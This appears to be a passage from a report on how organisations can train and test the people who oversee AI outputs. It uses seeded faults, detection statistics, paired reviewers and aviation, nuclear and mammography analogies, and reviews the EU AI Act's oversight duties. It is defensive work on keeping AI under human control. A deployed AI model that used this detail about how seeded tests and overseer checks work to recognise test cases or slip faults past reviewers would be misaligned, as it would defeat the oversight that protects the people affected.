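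**Retraining.** Before giving reviewers a new model, the company could have its best people examine a sample of the model's work in detail and add any new faults to the bank. A sample of 300 outputs has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that occurs in 1% of outputs. For a fault that occurs in 0.1% of outputs, the chance is only 26%, so the sample will miss some of the rarest and perhaps most serious faults. Aviation security also updates its training when threats change. CASRA reported in July 2025 that the European Commission had revised its training requirements for screeners because attackers were making fire bombs from everyday items such as lithium batteries.

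Two hours of practice measurably improved screeners' performance, so retraining every few months is at least feasible. But the screeners were learning to recognise objects already known to be dangerous. With a new model, a company has to discover the faults before it can train overseers to recognise them.

An organisation could find out which of the five parts work by introducing them at different times in different teams and comparing how many planted faults each team catches. The case for practice with feedback is already fairly good. Regular work without AI is most worth testing, because it has the least support and takes the most time.

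### When the AI is better than its overseers

Training may stop working when an AI system becomes better than anyone who could check it. Overseers learn from feedback, which has to come from someone who knows the right answer. If no one can tell which of the system's outputs are wrong, no one can collect its errors for practice or tell overseers what they missed. People also learn slowly, while a developer can release a much better model in a few months.

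An overseer might be able to check work that she could never have produced, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a puzzle in which people look for a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find the answer quickly, but everyone can see that "sky" is right. Similarly, the world's best chess players see patterns that other grandmasters miss, but those grandmasters can recognise a good idea when someone takes them through it.

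Easy checks help only if people make them. Kahneman and Klein discuss a question about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. It takes a few seconds to see that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Yet about half the students at top American universities got it wrong, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. Training could help by making such checks a habit, without having to make the overseer as capable as the AI.

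Checking isn't always easier, however. Suppose an agent searches a large program for security flaws and reports 12. A reviewer can confirm each one by showing that an attack works. But she would have to search the program herself to check for a thirteenth, and if the agent is better at this than she is, finding nothing would be only weak evidence that there isn't one.

She could instead plant ten flaws in the program before the agent starts. If the agent finds nine of them, it has probably found about 90% of the real ones too, so one or two probably remain beyond the 12 it found. This is a rough estimate, since ten flaws is a small sample, and it assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. She can use this method without being better than the agent at finding flaws, but she needs to know enough about them to plant realistic ones.

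## How should overseers be tested, and what does the law require?

An organisation can't measure how well its overseers catch faults just by looking at their ordinary work, because it never hears about most of the faults they miss. It needs to test them on cases where it already knows the right answer. Nuclear plants, breast screening services and airports all do this, in different ways.

### Reactor operators, mammogram readers and airport screeners

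An American reactor operator needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Applicants take a written examination and an operating test, which the NRC evaluates against criteria in its own manual, according to the eCFR, the US government's online version of federal regulations. The licence lasts six years, but operators have to keep showing that they deserve it:

- They complete a requalification programme of up to 24 months, and the next one starts promptly afterwards.
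- They pass a comprehensive written examination and, every year, an operating test in which they carry out a sample of the actions their job might require.
- They rehearse emergencies, often on a simulator. Some, such as a loss of coolant, come up every year. Others, such as a failed nuclear instrument or a fault in an automatic control system, come up every two years.
- They work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming normal duties.

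If an operator gets a poor result, the NRC may require more training, and evidence that the operator completed it, before the operator returns to licensed work. The eCFR also requires plants to offer an accelerated programme to operators whose evaluations clearly show they need it.

Earlier rules required the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to test every reactor operator during the operator's six-year licence (Federal Register, 1994). Plants can now run the tests themselves, but the NRC approves their programmes, can ask for copies of the tests and may still test operators directly. An AI company that tests its own overseers would, like a plant, have an interest in good scores, so an outside body should have the same powers.

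Mammogram readers see some real cancers, but not many. In the Swedish screening trial, about seven women in every 1,000 in the group without AI had a cancer that was found at screening or appeared before the next screening. A reader who examined mammograms from 5,000 such women in a year would encounter about 35 cancers, and might not hear about the missed ones until much later.

British readers therefore also take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that usually gives them two test sets a year, made from past screening cases with known outcomes. Cancers are far more common in these sets than in the clinic, so one set gives each reader a useful number of them. Readers decide which women they would recall, and their decisions are used to calculate both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. They can then review their mistakes and compare their results with other readers'. A reader with unusually poor results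 may need more training, but the scheme doesn't itself bar anyone from reading mammograms.

Threat image projection tests airport screeners during their normal work. At unpredictable intervals, software adds a realistic fake threat to the X-ray images a screener is checking. The screener immediately learns whether they caught it, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes. The airport can use the results to choose further training.

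| | What it measures | How often | After a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor licensing | Knowledge, and the ability to carry out normal and emergency actions | A written examination in each programme of up to two years, and an operating test every year | The NRC may require more training before the operator returns to work |
| PERFORMS | Hits and false alarms on a shared set of past cases | Usually twice a year | Feedback, and possibly more training |
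| Threat image projection | Hits on fictional threats during live work | Throughout the job, at unpredictable intervals | Immediate feedback and tailored training |

PERFORMS allows a fair comparison of readers because they all judge the same cases, but they know they are taking a test. Threat image projection tests screeners when they are tired or bored, but one screener may happen to get harder threats than another. AI overseers probably need both kinds of test.

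### Putting known faults in an overseer's work

A seeded test case is a known fault that an organisation places in an overseer's ordinary work to see whether they catch it. Suppose a company's reviewers each check 40 outputs a day from a coding agent. It could test them like this:

1. An experienced programmer picks a real fault from the past and confirms that the automatic checks don't catch it.
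2. Software puts the faulty code in a reviewer's queue, where it looks like the agent's other work.
3. The reviewer approves or flags it.
4. The software withdraws the code before it can take effect, and tells the reviewer whether they were right.
5. The company records the result, the kind of fault, and the versions of the AI model and the interface.

Reviewers should know that the company seeds faults, but not when. If a failure at step 4 could hurt someone, for example by leaving a false result in a patient's file, a separate test set would be safer.

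A company that counted only catches would reward reviewers for flagging everything. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of the seeded faults, but one wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs and the other 40%. If 980 of 1,000 outputs are sound, the first raises 49 false alarms and the second 392. Their d′ values are about 2.5 and 1.1, so the first is much better at telling faulty code from sound code.

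The company can measure false alarms on the agent's ordinary work, without seeding sound outputs, because nearly all of that work is sound and someone has to investigate the flags anyway. If a reviewer flags 70 of 1,000 ordinary outputs and 15 of the flagged outputs turn out to be faulty, the other 55 are false alarms. With about 980 sound outputs, the false-alarm rate is 5.6%.

### Why easier measures don't work

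Override rates are easy to collect because software records them automatically, but they are hard to interpret. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may defer to the system too much, but an auditor can't tell from this figure without knowing which recommendations were wrong. The same is true of the approval rates for coding agents.

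Suppose the system is wrong in five cases out of 100. An officer who overrides exactly those five follows it 95% of the time. So does an officer who overrides five cases at random, and that officer would usually catch none of the errors. To tell them apart, an auditor needs to know which recommendations were wrong.

Confidence is no better. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers were fairly or very confident after 34 of their 43 misses.

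A certificate shows that someone finished a course or passed a test on a particular day. The physicians who followed ChatGPT's errors had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, and the students trained on simulated reactor accidents had lost much of their skill within six months. The NRC tests operators every year and requires them to keep working shifts, so it doesn't treat a licence as lasting proof of skill.

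### How many seeded faults are enough?

A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 seeded faults has a measured hit rate of 80%, but luck plays a large part in a test this short. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how much. If p is the measured hit rate, n the number of faults, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Faults caught | Measured hit rate | 95% interval |
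|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

A reviewer who catches all 20 faults in a test might still miss about one in six overall. The intervals for 12 and 16 catches overlap a lot, so a manager could easily rank two reviewers with these scores in the wrong order. Each reviewer would need to judge about 80 faults for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true hit rates of 80% and 60%, and about 290 faults if the rates were 80% and 70%.

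At one seeded fault a day, 20 faults take four working weeks and 200 take most of a year. The company may well have replaced the AI model by then, in which case the early results would show how well the reviewer caught the old model's faults.

The company can measure a team much faster than an individual, because ten reviewers who each judge 20 faults in a month produce 200 results. If they all judge the same 20 faults, those results give less information than 200 independent ones. Some faults are much harder than others, as the class-times fault was in the coding experiment, so the team's average depends heavily on which faults the company chose. The company should therefore use as many different faults as it can.

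A pass mark can also fail good reviewers and pass weak ones. Suppose reviewers have to catch 16 of 20. A reviewer whose true hit rate is 80% would fail 37% of the time, and one whose true rate is 65% would pass 12% of the time. The company could give a second set of 20 to anyone who fails the first, and act only if they fail again. The better reviewer would then fail both sets 14% of the time, but the weaker one's chance of passing one of them would be 22%. The right balance depends on whether it is worse to retrain a good reviewer or to keep a poor one at work.

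### Seeding makes faults more common

If 2% of the agent's work is faulty, a reviewer who checks 40 outputs a day sees about 0.8 real faults. Adding one seeded fault a day raises the fault rate to 4.4%. People flag more readily when they expect more faults, as the radiologists did when cancer was common, so the test may overstate how many faults reviewers would catch without seeded faults.

This is mostly a problem for occasional tests. If a company seeds faults every day, reviewers normally work at the higher prevalence, and the score measures how they perform under it. Seeding may also improve their work. The EDPS warns that people lose vigilance when a system rarely fails, and recommends threat image projection to keep them engaged. But reviewers will also spend time on faults the company invented, and probably raise more false alarms on real work.

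A set with many faults can still help predict performance in the job. Suppose a reviewer takes a test in which half the outputs are faulty, catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 20% of the sound outputs, which gives a d′ of about 2.12. In her ordinary work she wrongly flags only 5%. If her d′ is the same in both settings:

z(H) = d′ + z(F) = 2.12 − 1.64 = 0.48

This corresponds to a hit rate of about 68% at work, well below her test score. The estimate is rough, since she may also be more tired or rushed at work.

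Reviewers may also learn to recognise seeded faults by their style, especially if the company writes them all by hand while the agent writes everything else. Using real faults from the agent's past work reduces this risk. The company can also compare the share of seeded faults that reviewers catch with the share they caught of real faults that came to light later. If they catch 90% of the seeded faults but only 50% of the real ones, the seeded faults are probably too easy to spot.

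### Faults nobody thought to seed

A test with seeded faults measures how well reviewers catch the kinds of fault that were seeded. Suppose they catch 80% of those, but 30% of the agent's real faults are of other kinds, and they catch only 30% of these. Their true hit rate is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%. Seeding more faults of the same kinds would make the 80% estimate more precise but no closer to 65%.

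A partial solution is to have people outside the training team write some of the test. They could include kinds of fault that reviewers haven't practised on, as the researchers did in testing airport screeners on unfamiliar bombs. Red-teamers would be a good choice.

Overseers can also be tested without seeded faults. The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", in which a second person checks important decisions. In one version, two people judge the same work without seeing each other's answers. Suppose the first finds 12 real faults in a batch and the second finds 10, six of which are the same. The second reviewer caught six of the first one's 12, which suggests a hit rate of about 50%. The second reviewer's 10 faults are then about half of the total, so the batch had around 20. Together the reviewers found 16, which leaves about four undetected.

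This calculation, which ecologists also use to estimate how many fish are in a lake, assumes that one reviewer's chance of finding a fault doesn't depend on whether the other found it. If both reviewers overlook the same area, such as refunds, they will miss the same faults and the estimate will be too low. Pairing people with different backgrounds should help, as should comparing a person's results with those of an automatic check that works differently.

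### Testing the person and the interface together

Under NRC rules, an operator's licence covers one facility and only the controls named in the licence, and a simulator used for evaluations must closely match the plant's controls. A reviewer's test score likewise applies to a particular interface and could be out of date as soon as the developer redesigns the screen.

A low score could lead to the wrong repair if the company assumed it knew the cause. Suppose ten reviewers judge the same 20 seeded faults. If one reviewer misses faults that nearly everyone else catches, the problem is probably with that reviewer. If nearly everyone misses the same fault, the screen may be hiding it, or they may all lack the same piece of knowledge. A second test, in which reviewers have plenty of time and all the relevant evidence side by side, can separate these explanations:

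| On the usual screen | With time and all the evidence | Likely problem | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers miss it | Most catch it | The screen hides the evidence, or people are too rushed | Change the screen or the workload |
| Most reviewers miss it | Most still miss it | A shared gap in knowledge, or an unclear rule | Train everyone or clarify the rule |
| One reviewer misses it | That reviewer catches it | Attention, or not knowing where to look | Practice on the usual screen |
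| One reviewer misses it | That reviewer still misses it | Domain skill | Training in the work itself |

Showing reviewers a case they have just missed would tell them something was wrong with it, so the second test should use similar faults, mixed with sound outputs. The company should also look for patterns over many faults, since a reviewer who misses one fault and later catches a similar one may only have been lucky the second time.

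Sometimes neither training nor a new interface would improve oversight. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. A test that counted only overrides would have given advisers under those managers poor scores, even if they had noticed every mistake. A better test would record what overseers did and also ask them privately what they thought of each case.

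Overseers may also put their employer's interests first. The EDPS describes a European Commission study with 1,400 professionals who used AI recommendations on hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests above fairness. To check whether its own staff do this, a company should mix some test cases into their work in which the right decision costs it money.

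### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them. Its main rules on oversight cover high-risk systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices (Annex I).

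| Article | Who has to act | Main duty on oversight | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support the development of AI literacy among staff | Now, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design systems that people can oversee effectively | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign competent, trained and authorised overseers, and support them | The same dates as Article 14 |

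The current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, requires suitable "human-machine interface tools". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This last requirement offers weak protection if it leads only to warnings, which had little effect in the experiments described earlier.

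Police and other users of remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, face a stricter rule. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent, trained and authorised people must confirm it separately. If each would catch 80% of false matches independently, 4% would get past both, compared with 20% if the second person copied the first. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

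Deployers must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Neither article defines how much competence is necessary, sets a minimum hit rate or requires a test. The Digital Services Act requires published figures on moderators' training and language skills, but neither article requires deployers to publish figures on their overseers. McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody explains how companies should comply with the requirement for a competent overseer.

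This division creates a practical difficulty because a poor result may be due to the interface, which the provider controls, or to the overseer, whom the deployer chose. The Act lets providers specify oversight measures for deployers to carry out, and it requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, so a provider could supply a set of seeded faults and tell deployers to use it. Deployers must also monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider, so they could report faults that even their best overseers missed.

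The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but postponed their application, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also weakened Article 4, partly because of the burden on smaller companies. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

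The exemptions are considerable. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for some products if other EU laws give at least equal protection. Many of the agents in this report probably don't count as high-risk. For example, a company that used one to write a club's billing software would normally have duties under Article 4 but not Article 26.

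### Unfinished standards and the EDPS's advice

Technical standards could make these duties more precise. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has approved and listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The quality management standard seems to be the first listed for the AI Act's high-risk rules. Digital Policy Alert reports that it took effect on 14 October 2026.

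The standard on human oversight is still a draft. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes clauses on testing for automation bias and on training material for overseers. Its contents list mentions competency requirements for reviewers only in the part on remote biometric identification. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so the draft may improve interfaces more than the skill of the people who use them.

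The public could comment on the draft standard on human oversight until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. To speed up work on AI, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an emergency procedure that lets a standard skip the final vote if it gets a positive response at this stage. Comments then have to wait for the next version, so if the draft takes this route, the first version could keep any gaps that commenters found. The European Ombudsman has asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

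The 2026 amendments also require the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26. The guidelines could explain what counts as competence, and they seem a better place than the draft standard for advice on testing a deployer's staff.

Until then, the EDPS's 2025 advice is more specific than the law, though it isn't binding. The EDPS recommends that overseers have expertise in the field where the system makes decisions, enough time for each case, and the authority to override it without fearing for their jobs. Training should include examples of the system's failures and explain whether a miss or a false alarm would do more harm. Regular external audits should check how much overseers depend on the system, whether they should record their own judgement before seeing its answer, and whether the interface supports them.

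It also recommends "awareness checkpoints", such as simulated anomalies or short questions about a scenario, and calls for standard measures of how well oversight works. It advises organisations to investigate the alerts, procedures and workload before blaming an overseer for a miss. Seeded tests would need the same approach, since overseers who expect punishment for every miss have a strong reason to flag too much or warn each other about the test cases.

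A deployer could start keeping a record now for each group of overseers, covering their hit and false-alarm rates, the number and kinds of seeded faults, the interface version, and what the deployer changed after poor results. An inspector could learn much more about the overseers' competence from that record than from course certificates.
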